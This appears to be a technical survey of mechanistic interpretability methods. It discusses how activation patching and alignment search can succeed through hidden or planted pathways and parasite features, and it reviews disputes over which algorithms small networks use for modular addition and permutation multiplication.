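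One possible check is to move the altered state to the nearest mixture of natural A states and see whether the answer is still A. For B input 1, the total drops to zero and the answer is no longer A. But the same happens to B input 2, which used only a natural unit, so this check can reject a switch that involved no hidden pathway.

A hidden pathway can also have no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend their network with a class C, whose score rises with a number v supplied by the context. For B input 1, the altered network answers A while v is below 0.75 and C when v is higher. On natural inputs, the network never answers C while v is below 1. A researcher who tested only contexts with v below 0.75 would not see the altered network's answer change to C.

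Whether a divergence is harmful therefore depends on the claim being made. A hidden pathway may not matter to an engineer who only wants to control a model's output, but it does matter to a researcher who claims that the model normally works the way the intervention suggests.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

Researchers often patch a single direction in a layer instead of whole neurons. They measure how far each of two states extends along the direction, then shift one state along it until the two measurements match. Geiger and colleagues' distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find a direction for which this shift changes the output as a proposed algorithm predicts.

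Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how such a search can mislead in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Their toy network copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

hidden state = (x, 0, x), output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x

Unit h₃ carries the signal. Unit h₁ also holds x but is disconnected, because its output weight is zero. Unit h₂ is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but is zero on every input.

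Suppose x is 1, and a researcher patches in the value from a run where x is 5. Patching h₃ correctly gives an output of 5. Patching along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ also gives 5, because it changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. The disconnected unit, h₁, differs between the two runs, and the patch transfers part of that difference to the dormant unit, h₂, which changes the output. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone would have had no effect.

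Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model chooses between two names. They swapped the order of the names in the first half of the sentence and looked for a direction that carries this order. Patching the entire eighth-layer MLP at the last token strengthened the model's preference for the right name by 8%, but patching a single direction within that MLP, which they found by alignment search, weakened it by 46.7%. One direction can have a larger effect than the whole layer because patching the layer puts the MLP in a state that occurs naturally, whereas patching the direction creates a new one.

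This MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of its directions can't affect the output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lay in this null space, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. For a direction in the residual stream that they considered faithful to the model's mechanism, a similar removal reduced the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%. (An effect above 100% means that the model on average preferred the other name.)

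In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural states usually vary in some directions that the next layer ignores, so a direction that correctly describes the computation can lie partly in the null space.

They illustrate this with the toy network, where even the direction of h₃, which carries the signal, lies partly in the null space of the output weights. When they removed that part and repeated the swap from 5 into 1, the output was only 1.8. They conclude that the test can reject a direction that the test's inventors consider faithful.

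This result depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues' test rescales it to length 1, which makes the output 5, although a footnote in the reply says that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger. The misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because the toy network's output depends on only one direction. The example supports the point about null spaces, but in this network the rescaled test can't distinguish the faithful direction from the misleading one.

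Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are somewhat artificial in the toy network, because rotating its hidden coordinates makes the misleading direction play the role of h₃. The alternative description is much less natural in GPT-2, because a rotation with the same effect would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the part of the residual stream that bypasses the MLP.

Wu and colleagues also object that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model does the task correctly 91.6% of the time. They would treat that as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in the original paper that several components often share one signal, so a component that removes nearly half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Both points seem fair. The experiment shows that a dormant pathway can have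 a large effect in a real model, but a researcher who required a high rate of changed answers would have rejected this direction.

The two sides later moved closer together. The conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) added Atticus Geiger, who had also signed the reply, as an author. It states that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset, and that patching the residual stream is safer.

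### Planting hidden pathways on purpose

This dispute was hard to settle partly because nobody knew which successful interventions in a real model had used the wrong route. Liu and Chen (2026) solved this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding hidden pathways to four models (GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B). The models perform two tasks. In one, they choose between "is" and "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, they choose between "he" and "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that".

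Each model version with planted pathways contained 24 extra units that read the input to a later MLP. Each unit had a threshold slightly above the highest value it received on any test prompt. The units were therefore inactive unless an intervention pushed the network beyond its usual range, so they didn't change the model's normal answers. After every successful intervention, Liu and Chen switched the planted units off. If the answer changed back, the intervention had worked by the wrong route. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations.

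New units could act through four types of pathway. They could write directly to the output, drive one existing neuron, or drive 64. In the fourth type, which was the hardest to detect, they drove 128 existing neurons but kept each within its natural range, so only the combination of values was unusual.

Liu and Chen tested whether wrong-route successes can be identified by how far the altered state lies from the nearest natural one. They scored this distance measure by the probability that it ranks a random wrong-route success as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the pronoun task, it scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means that wrong-route successes were usually closer to natural states than genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking shift change the answer, while the model's own mechanism often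 needs a larger one.

Distance was more useful when the analysis included failed interventions and the goal was to find any intervention in which the planted units supplied more than half of the final logit difference. Large shifts are more likely both to activate hidden units and to fail. But researchers usually draw conclusions from successful interventions, and distance was of little use among those.

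Liu and Chen's alternative looks at what happens after the intervention. They record the range of each later MLP neuron on natural prompts that lead to the same answer. Then they repeat the intervention while clamping these neurons, which means holding each one within its recorded range, and measure how much of the logit difference disappears:

score = (logit difference − logit difference with clamping) / typical natural logit difference

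For example, suppose the altered model gives "are" a 4-logit advantage, clamping reduces this to 1, and the typical natural difference is 3. The score is (4 − 1) / 3 = 1, which means that activity outside the natural range contributed as much as the typical natural difference. A change that has no effect on later layers scores zero, however far the altered state is from natural ones.

| Planted pathway | Distance from the nearest natural state | Clamping each neuron | Clamping after moving to a natural combination |
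|---|---|---|---|
| New units that write to the output | 0.21–0.61 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| One existing neuron | 0.25–0.60 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| 64 existing neurons | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| 128 neurons within their ranges | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

The ranges cover both tasks and all four models. The scores in the top three rows are high partly because these pathways produce the kind of activity that clamping removes. Liu and Chen treat these scores as a sanity check.

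The last row shows the harder test. Two neurons might each vary between 0 and 1 on natural inputs but never both be near 1, and clamping them separately would still allow (1, 1). To catch such cases, Liu and Chen first moved the later activations towards the combinations found in similar natural runs. This raised the Pythia models' scores to between 0.73 and 0.85, but on the pronoun task the method scored only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen, close to chance.

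### When the search finds the shortcut

Alignment search often found the planted pathways by itself, because gradient descent favours any direction that produces the required answer. In models with one of the first three types of pathway, 81% to 100% of the search's successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on the planted units. That share varied much more on the "is" or "are" task, from 0.2–7% in GPT-2 to 47–76% in Qwen.

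Liu and Chen also prevented the search from using the direction it had found in the unmodified model or the 32 directions in which natural states varied most. If those directions contain the model's real signal, the search should fail. It still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples in the pronoun task, and most successes came from the planted units. A high success rate from an optimised search is therefore poor evidence about a model's normal mechanism if an easier shortcut exists.

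In GPT-2, penalising unusual downstream activity reduced the share of pronoun-task successes that depended mainly on the first three types of pathway from nearly 100% to under 5%, while the success rate dropped only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when the search couldn't use the excluded directions, at least 92% of its remaining successes still depended on the planted units, so the penalty works only if the search has a genuine route available.

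Planted pathways don't show how often hidden ones occur in ordinary models, so Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to the four models without any planted units. For standard methods, including patching whole states and ordinary alignment search, at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task scored above 1. In Pythia-6.9B, they also ran searches that excluded only the direction of greatest variation and the one found by the ordinary search. None of the 2,232 successes scored above 1, probably because the model's real signal extends beyond the excluded directions.

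In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes on the "is" or "are" task and 10 of 71 on the pronoun task scored above 1 with the same two directions excluded. All of them came from interventions at the last token that drove normally active neurons beyond their ranges. Liu and Chen call them candidates for wrong-route successes because there is no planted unit to switch off to confirm the diagnosis. Later components may also respond to the clamping itself, which would make the score unreliable.

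The low rates for standard methods are reassuring only about pathways that push neurons out of range. In models with planted units, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-route successes from the first three types, but at most 2.6% of those from pathways whose neurons stayed in range. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it can miss routes that run through attention or other token positions.

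### Parasite features

An intervention can also mislead by connecting two directions that are both active on natural inputs. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues imagine adding one neuron to a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. The neuron records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, so adding it doesn't change the model's output on any input.

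A linear change of coordinates can combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb's number. Copying the combined value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then changes "is" to "are", so the model passes an intervention test for the absurd rule that women take plural verbs. Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature, and they found one for this rule in Pythia-1B without adding a neuron.

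Their theorem gives three conditions under which an invertible linear map can always create such a feature:

- One direction cleanly separates the inputs into two classes.
- Moving far enough along another direction reliably changes the output.
- States of the same class lie close enough together along the separating direction, compared with the distance between the classes.

Under these conditions, the network passes the test for an algorithm in which the class controls the output, whether or not the two directions have any connection in normal use. The map makes this possible because it can read from one direction and write to another:

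new state = base state + (source reading − base reading) × write direction

Suppose the two classes have readings near −1 and +1, and readings within a class differ by at most 0.1. A shift of 10 along the output direction always changes the answer, and a shift below 1 never does. If the map multiplies differences in the reading by 6, a swap between classes shifts the state by about 12 and changes the answer, while a swap within a class shifts it by at most 0.6 and does not. A genuine feature would produce the same pattern.

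Allowing only rotations makes parasite features harder to create, because a rotation has to read and write along the same direction and can't amplify the difference. But Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can still produce them if the classes are far enough apart.

### The carry in Llama's addition

Sutter and colleagues then studied a more plausible feature, the carry in addition. When people add 27 and 64 on paper, they carry a one to the tens column because 7 + 4 is more than 9. An existing benchmark of interpretability methods included the hypothesis that a model computes the same carry. If Llama 3.1 8B does, replacing its carry value for 27 + 64 with its value for 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

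Rotations had failed to find such a feature. Sutter and colleagues allowed slightly more freedom by adding a linear map within a two-dimensional plane of the residual stream, then swapped one coordinate of that plane. At layer 20, the swap changed the tens digit as the carry hypothesis predicts.

To see how the intervention worked, the researchers moved the model's state to many points in the plane and recorded the answers. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but moving the state along the other changed the answer by 10. When the researchers did the same for a genuine feature, subject-verb agreement in number, the model's unmodified states already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs. In the addition case, the plane seems to combine a direction that records the carry with a separate one that changes the answer.

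They then removed the whole plane from the residual stream, and the model's accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. When they removed random planes of the same size instead, accuracy averaged 99.12%, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points over ten trials. The drop is slightly larger than expected from removing a random plane, but tiny for a plane that supposedly carries a necessary step of the calculation.

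Sutter and colleagues regard a small drop as strong evidence that the model ignores the plane, but not as full proof, because other components may compensate, as in the self-repair experiments.

A second control further weakens the carry interpretation. The same kind of map was trained to make the carry change the answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. Every version succeeded at least 96.6% of the time, although no ordinary method of addition uses a carry to change the answer by 7. Training a map this flexible would probably also succeed for 10 whether or not the model used a carry, so success for 10 has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

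The experiment undermines the inference from a successful swap to a discrete variable in the model's own procedure. The control doesn't show that Llama has no carry, because the model could store one in a form that linear maps don't capture. It also leaves open how the model adds.

Parasite features may also be hard to detect with the methods Liu and Chen tested. If the output direction is active on natural inputs, the altered state can resemble states the model often produces on other inputs. Later neurons might then stay within their usual ranges, and clamping them to those ranges would have little effect.

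### Do temperature, noise and ablation have the same problem?

These studies tested interventions that copy a state, replace it or shift it in a chosen direction, often after a search for the direction that worked best. They did not test temperature changes or random noise, or measure how often a network gives the right answer by the wrong route after an ablation. Extending their conclusions to temperature, noise or ablation is an inference, and the risk of a right answer by the wrong route is different for each.

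Changing the sampling temperature is the safest perturbation, because it acts after the last layer and can't create an unusual internal state in the same forward pass. Later passes may still have unusual internal states if the model samples an unlikely token and continues from it.

Attention scaling changes internal states, so later layers may receive unfamiliar input and fail even if the head selects the right position. The failed attempt to sharpen attention in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct suggested that this can happen.

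Noise could activate hidden units by chance. Suppose a network has 100 silent units, each with an input of 1 and a threshold of 2.5. If each unit receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, a given unit becomes active only 0.13% of the time, but at least one of the 100 becomes active about 13% of the time. At a standard deviation of 1, at least one almost certainly will. Accuracy could then fall sharply because of units that play no part in the normal computation, and the fall might look like the failure of a discrete state.

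Random noise is less likely than alignment search to give the right answer through a hidden pathway, because it isn't optimised to produce a predicted answer. With noise, the greater risk is a misleading failure. Ablation carries both risks, because an unnatural replacement value can disrupt later layers, and a normally inactive backup can keep the answer correct.

To investigate these failures, a researcher could rerun the noisy network while clamping later neurons to their natural ranges. If accuracy recovered, at least some of the damage must have depended on values outside those ranges. This wouldn't prove that a hidden pathway was responsible, because clamping would also remove some of the noise that had reached those neurons.

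## Can the same test results fit two different algorithms?

Even an intervention that acts on a network's normal mechanism may not show which algorithm the network runs, because the result can fit two different algorithms. The clearest examples are small networks trained on arithmetic. Researchers can test these networks on every possible input and write out the candidate algorithms in full, but have still disagreed about which ones the networks use.

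### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means finding the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually answered nearly all the others correctly.

According to their analysis, the network uses a version of the clock method with several circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at an angle of w · a, where w = k · 360° / 113. The attention and MLP layers combine the two numbers' angles by a standard identity:

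cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

A matching identity gives the sine. The output matrix then gives each possible answer c a logit equal to the sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over all the circles. Every term is largest when c is the right answer.

Addition modulo 7 shows why several circles help. The sum 5 + 4 is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2. With two circles, of frequencies 1 and 2, the possible answers get these scores:

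| Answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The right answer leads by only 0.38 on the first circle alone, but by 1.60 on both circles together. Modulo 113, a single circle would give a lead of just 0.0015. The network used five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

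### Removing frequencies

A Fourier transform rewrites any pattern as a sum of waves with different frequencies. Fourier ablation sets some of those waves to zero. Nanda and colleagues applied it to the table of logits for all pairs of inputs. Removing any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss substantially, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Keeping only the waves at the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%.

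They also tested the MLP, where only ten directions should matter if the network uses the algorithm, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those directions halved the loss. Removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability.

These results are strong evidence that the network isn't using a lookup table. Nanda and colleagues expected memorised answers to be spread over many frequencies, so that removing a few frequencies would barely affect the answers.

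The argument depends on choosing the right waves. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a later study, examines networks that multiply modulo a prime number. Their embeddings seem to use all frequencies under the ordinary Fourier transform, but only a few under a transform suited to multiplication, because the networks turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. A network can add these exponents by rotation. A researcher who removed a few ordinary frequencies from such a network might see little damage and wrongly conclude that it had memorised the multiplication table.

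### Clock and Pizza

Fourier ablation can't distinguish between two algorithms that use the same circles, even when it targets the right frequencies. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59 and found a second algorithm, which they call the Pizza. They call Nanda and colleagues' method the Clock.

Both start by placing the two numbers on a circle. The Clock adds their angles, which requires multiplying coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other. The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two points, which usually lies inside the circle:

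midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same total have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify that line to find the total. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU neurons because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The two algorithms give these logits on each circle:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

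Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The Pizza's extra factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On a twelve-hour clock, four pairs that all add up to 2 o'clock give the right answer these logits:

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, 10 and 4 are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. The Pizza therefore can't compute 10 + 4 from this circle alone, but circles with other frequencies can make up for this.

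Removing a key frequency damages both the Clock and Pizza algorithms, because both need the circle of embeddings at that frequency. Removing an unused frequency harms neither. These results therefore give a likelihood ratio close to 1 between Clock and Pizza, but they are strong evidence against a lookup table.

### Two measures that separate them

Zhong and colleagues used the formulas to find measurements on which the algorithms differ. One of these, gradient symmetry, compares how the logits respond to a tiny change in each number's embedding. It is the average cosine similarity between the two responses. The Pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so a change to either has the same effect. The Clock algorithm multiplies the embeddings, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. Gradient symmetry was 99.4% in a transformer with constant attention weights and 33.4%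 in one with ordinary attention.

The other measure, distance irrelevance, uses only the logits of the correct answers. It groups the sums by the difference between their two numbers, then divides the average spread of the logits within each group by the overall spread. A value near 0 means this difference explains most of the variation, as expected if the network uses the Pizza algorithm. The constant-attention transformer scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85.

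High gradient symmetry is evidence against the Clock, but it doesn't establish the Pizza. Constant attention gives both embeddings equal weight before the MLP, so almost any algorithm in that network would have nearly symmetric gradients. Zhong and colleagues therefore use symmetry to rule out the Clock and treat the dependence on distance as decisive for the Pizza.

An ablation that kept only one circle in each network's embeddings also distinguished the two networks, once the researchers looked at which sums failed. The constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero at certain differences between the two numbers being added, while the ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's logits after the ablation, and the Clock formula explained 75%.

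A test between the Clock and the Pizza can favour one of them in a network that uses neither. Some networks may also use both. Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with settings between constant and ordinary attention, and suggest that some run the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers met a strict standard for circular embeddings, and for transformers with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. In some of the others, the embeddings formed lines or three-dimensional curves, and nobody had worked out their algorithms.

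### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. The paper compares this to breadth-first search, a method of exploring a network of connections, which programmers can implement with different data structures.

Their common algorithm resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which breaks a remainder problem into smaller ones. For example, suppose we want to find a total modulo 12, and we know it leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by either 3 or 4. The first remainder narrows the answer to 2, 5, 8 or 11, and the second narrows it to 2, 6 or 10, so the answer is 2.

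These sets are cosets, which here means equally spaced numbers around the circle. A prime modulus such as 59 has no useful cosets, so McCracken and colleagues define approximate ones. An approximate coset is the set of numbers at a run of neighbouring positions on the circle with frequency k, though these numbers may be far apart in ordinary order. Each neuron responds to such a run, and neurons with different frequencies respond to different runs. The answer is the number consistent with all of these runs.

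They prove that a few random frequencies are usually enough. If each frequency contributes a wave of height 1, their bound implies that with six frequencies modulo 113, the right answer leads every other by more than 0.6 with a probability of at least 90%. The number of frequencies required grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and so did the number they counted in trained networks.

The main evidence comes from replacing neurons with formulas. In networks with one to four layers, including both Clock and Pizza designs, first-layer neurons closely matched a sum of two waves, one for each of the inputs a and b. Replacing neurons with fitted waves generally left accuracy unchanged, though later layers of the transformers also needed waves that depend on a + b.

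This is good evidence that the networks share a building block. It is weaker evidence for the Chinese Remainder description, because McCracken and colleagues prove that any first-layer neuron of this form responds to an approximate coset. So once the waves fit, the description follows and adds no new prediction about that layer. The unified account does not contradict Zhong and colleagues' measurements, since networks that share a building block can still differ in how their logits depend on distance.

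*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) offers a way to connect the Pizza and Clock accounts by tracing the shape of the internal states to how the waves for the two inputs line up in the first layer. From the second layer on, the states form either a disc, like the Pizza's midpoints, or a circle, like the Clock's angles. The disc can be a stage on the way to the circle.

Several recent papers make claims at this shared level. *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) studies a transformer that adds modulo 59, whether the prompt gives the numbers directly or assigns them to variables. One MLP did the addition in both cases, and the input to each of its neurons was a sum of two waves. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in both Clock and Pizza designs, so it identifies the family of algorithms but doesn't distinguish between the two.

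### Matrices or cosets?

A longer dispute concerns permutations. The 120 ways to rearrange five items form what mathematicians call a group, in which multiplying two permutations means carrying out one and then the other. The numbers modulo 113 also form a group under addition.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm for any finite group. It uses a representation ρ, which assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the elements. The network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each possible answer c by the trace of ρ(ab) · ρ(c⁻¹). The trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries, is largest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, so Nanda and colleagues' algorithm is a special case.

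A network with one hidden layer seemed to use only two representations of permutations. The sign representation is a single number, +1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. Removing the directions for ρ(ab), the standard representation's matrix for the product ab, from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, while removing those for ρ(a) and ρ(b) alone had no effect. Replacing the relevant neurons with exact matrix entries lowered the loss by 70%.

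In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup and came to a different conclusion. They noticed that a typical neuron's input took only a few distinct values, which matched the cosets of some subgroup. One such coset contains the 24 permutations that move item 5 to place 1.

Two neurons can test for this coset without multiplying matrices. Suppose the first permutation moves item 5 to place j, and the second moves whatever is in place k to place 1. Together they move item 5 to place 1 only if j = k. Give places 1 to 5 the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. If a neuron subtracts the value of place j from the value of place k, it gets zero exactly when the places match, so a positive result rules out the coset. ReLU turns negative results into zero, so a second neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect those mismatches.

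The 25 combinations of item and place together identify every permutation. Each neuron gives only partial information, like a rule in a bag of heuristics, but together the neurons form a general procedure that covers all 14,400 pairs of permutations.

### Why the ablations did not decide

Stander and colleagues removed every neuron whose inputs were not concentrated on cosets. Accuracy did not change in 126 of 128 networks, and it fell to 99% and 98% in the other two. This shows that the remaining neurons are enough to keep accuracy at or near its original level, but the matrix algorithm could use the same neurons.

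Chughtai and colleagues' ablation results, taken as evidence for the matrix algorithm, also fit the coset algorithm. A quantity that is constant on cosets automatically concentrates on certain representations. Stander and colleagues also prove that a network that counts shared cosets will have logits that correlate with the traces in the matrix algorithm. Removing the directions for ρ(ab) would therefore damage a coset network too.

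To go further, Stander and colleagues tested specific properties of the coset circuit:

| Change to the network | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Swap the embeddings of the two permutations | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of one permutation's contribution | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100%, with a lower loss |
| Add noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 97.8% |
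| Add noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 | 88% |

They consider the absolute-value result especially strong evidence for the coset account. A neuron that outputs |x| detects both positive and negative mismatches, so performance should improve if that account is right. They see no reason to expect an improvement under the matrix account.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then ran the same interventions on a network where they knew the coset explanation could not hold. The results went in the same direction. Such interventions can still refute an explanation, but passing them supports it only weakly. For example, reversing one sign would disrupt almost any mechanism that compares two inputs by cancelling them, so it isn't surprising that doing so breaks the network.

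### A proof as a test

Wu and colleagues propose an account that includes both earlier observations. The representation's matrices permute a small set of vectors, which for the standard representation are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors, and each neuron compares a reading from the first permutation with a reading from the second. Each neuron's input is therefore both a combination of entries from one representation and constant on cosets, which are the two properties the earlier teams described.

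The new account also explains why networks learn the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The smallest suitable set for that other representation has ten vectors instead of five, so a complete circuit for it needs 100 neurons instead of 25.

Wu and colleagues tested the explanation by using it to prove lower bounds on accuracy. They built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculated how far its logits can differ from the real network's. If the idealised network's logit for the right answer is at least 5 higher than any other, and the difference between the networks can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must be right on that input. Because the idealised network treats all inputs symmetrically, one forward pass is enough to find its lead on every input.

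The new account guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks trained on permutations of five items, and computing the guarantee took about a third of the time needed to check every input. The coset account gave a guaranteed minimum accuracy of 0% for all 100 networks.

A high bound strongly supports an explanation, because one that missed much of the network's structure would leave too large a difference between the real and idealised logits. A low bound is harder to interpret, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have translated the coset account too pessimistically. In many of the networks without a useful bound, they found actual departures from their own account, such as missing pairs of vectors. Yet all the networks they examined had both properties that the earlier teams had reported, so those properties alone could not distinguish the networks that the new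 account explains from those that it doesn't.

### One network, several descriptions

The disputes so far concern particular networks, but there are also general reasons to expect such disputes. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits.

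The same test results can fit two different algorithms, as in a small network that reports whether two bits differ. It has two hidden neurons. One is 1 only when the bits are 1 and 0, the other is 1 only when they are 0 and 1, and the output is "yes" if their sum is above 0.5. The last step could be OR ("at least one neuron is on") or exclusive-or ("exactly one is on"). The two descriptions agree on all four inputs because no input turns both neurons on. Forcing both on gives "yes", which shows that the last step acts as OR in that state, but both descriptions remain correct for everything the network normally does.

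The meaning of a network's internal states can be just as ambiguous. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, count 12,656 ways to relabel the numbers modulo 113 that keep every addition true. For example, modulo 7, doubling every number turns 5 + 4 = 2 into 3 + 1 = 4, which is also true. Such a relabelling also changes which frequency each circle appears to have. Training on addition alone therefore doesn't determine which number an answer token stands for. Adding a second task, picking the larger of two numbers, leaves only one labelling.

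In the most general result, Sutter and colleagues proved that unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm that gives the same answers. For example, suppose a network adds hours on a twelve-hour clock using a lookup table, with a different internal state for each of the 144 sums, and a researcher wants to show that the network stores the total as an angle.

The researcher builds a map that assigns each state two labels, an angle and the original pair of numbers. The state for 9 + 5 gets the angle 60° and the label (9, 5). An interchange intervention replaces its angle with the one from 1 + 2, which is 90°. No input has the labels 90° and (9, 5), so the researcher can map them to any unused state. If the researcher picks one very close to the state for 1 + 2, the network answers 3. The Clock predicts the same answer, so the lookup table passes the test.

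In this example the map does the addition, and the network only provides states that lead to each possible answer. The construction requires that different inputs produce different states and that later layers can produce each answer from many states. Ordinary networks can easily meet these conditions, so a perfect match under an unrestricted map has a likelihood ratio of 1.

### Ways to restrict the match

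The most common reply is to allow only linear maps. This blocks the construction above but not parasite features, and it can miss variables that the network stores in a curved form. A claim that a network implements an algorithm has to include the kind of map allowed, because a different kind can change whether the claim holds.

The bit-comparing circuit from Geiger and colleagues failed the test for the algorithm that compares B₁ with B₂, because the circuit's output copies D₂ (the final answer) and ignores D₁. But a researcher can instead define B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as 1 whenever D₁ = D₂. Setting B₁ to 0 while holding B₂ at 1 then means setting both D₁ and D₂ to 0, and the output becomes 0, as the algorithm requires. Geiger and colleagues note that the two models translate into each other exactly. Whether the circuit implements the algorithm therefore depends on whether changing D₁ and D₂ together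 counts as one basic intervention.

Another reply is to test whether the match generalises. Geiger and colleagues argue that generalisation and prediction are the best setting for these questions. In the lookup-table example, a researcher could fit the map on half of the sums and test it on the other half. A map that merely lists the states would have no entry for the new ones, while a map that reads a real angle should keep working. This check is useful but incomplete, because a flexible enough map might itself learn to add and so generalise.

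Several descriptions of a network can also be true at different levels of detail. "Adds by combining waves" and "runs the Pizza" can both describe one network, just as "breadth-first search" and "breadth-first search with a queue" can both describe one program. But the descriptions must be compatible. Clock and Pizza make different predictions about 10 + 4, so they can't both be the full account of the same circle.

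### Naming a class of mechanisms

A result that fits several algorithms can still rule out others. Suppose a researcher considers a lookup table, the Clock and the Pizza equally likely, then finds that removing the key frequencies destroys performance. Suppose also that this result has a probability of 0.95 under either rotation algorithm and 0.01 under the table. The table's probability falls to about 0.5%, and the other two rise to just under 50% each. The researcher can be confident that the network uses circles, but knows no more than before about which of the two algorithms it runs. The network might also run an algorithm that isn't on the list, since many of Zhong and colleagues' networks were not circular.

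Riemenschneider and Frank removed selected Fourier directions in networks trained on several arithmetic tasks, and accuracy fell by at least 96 percentage points every time. They conclude only that the networks rely on Fourier-structured mechanisms, and the ablations don't support a more specific claim.

Sun and Toneva try to detect whether networks share a mechanism without first identifying that mechanism. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. They turned each program into 100 transformers and used the networks' internal vectors to measure how hard it was to tell two programs apart, on a scale where 1 means indistinguishable. Pairs of different sorting programs averaged 0.43, while pairs of a sorting program and a counting program averaged 0.01. The measure therefore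 distinguished individual programs and also separated the sorting programs from the counting programs.

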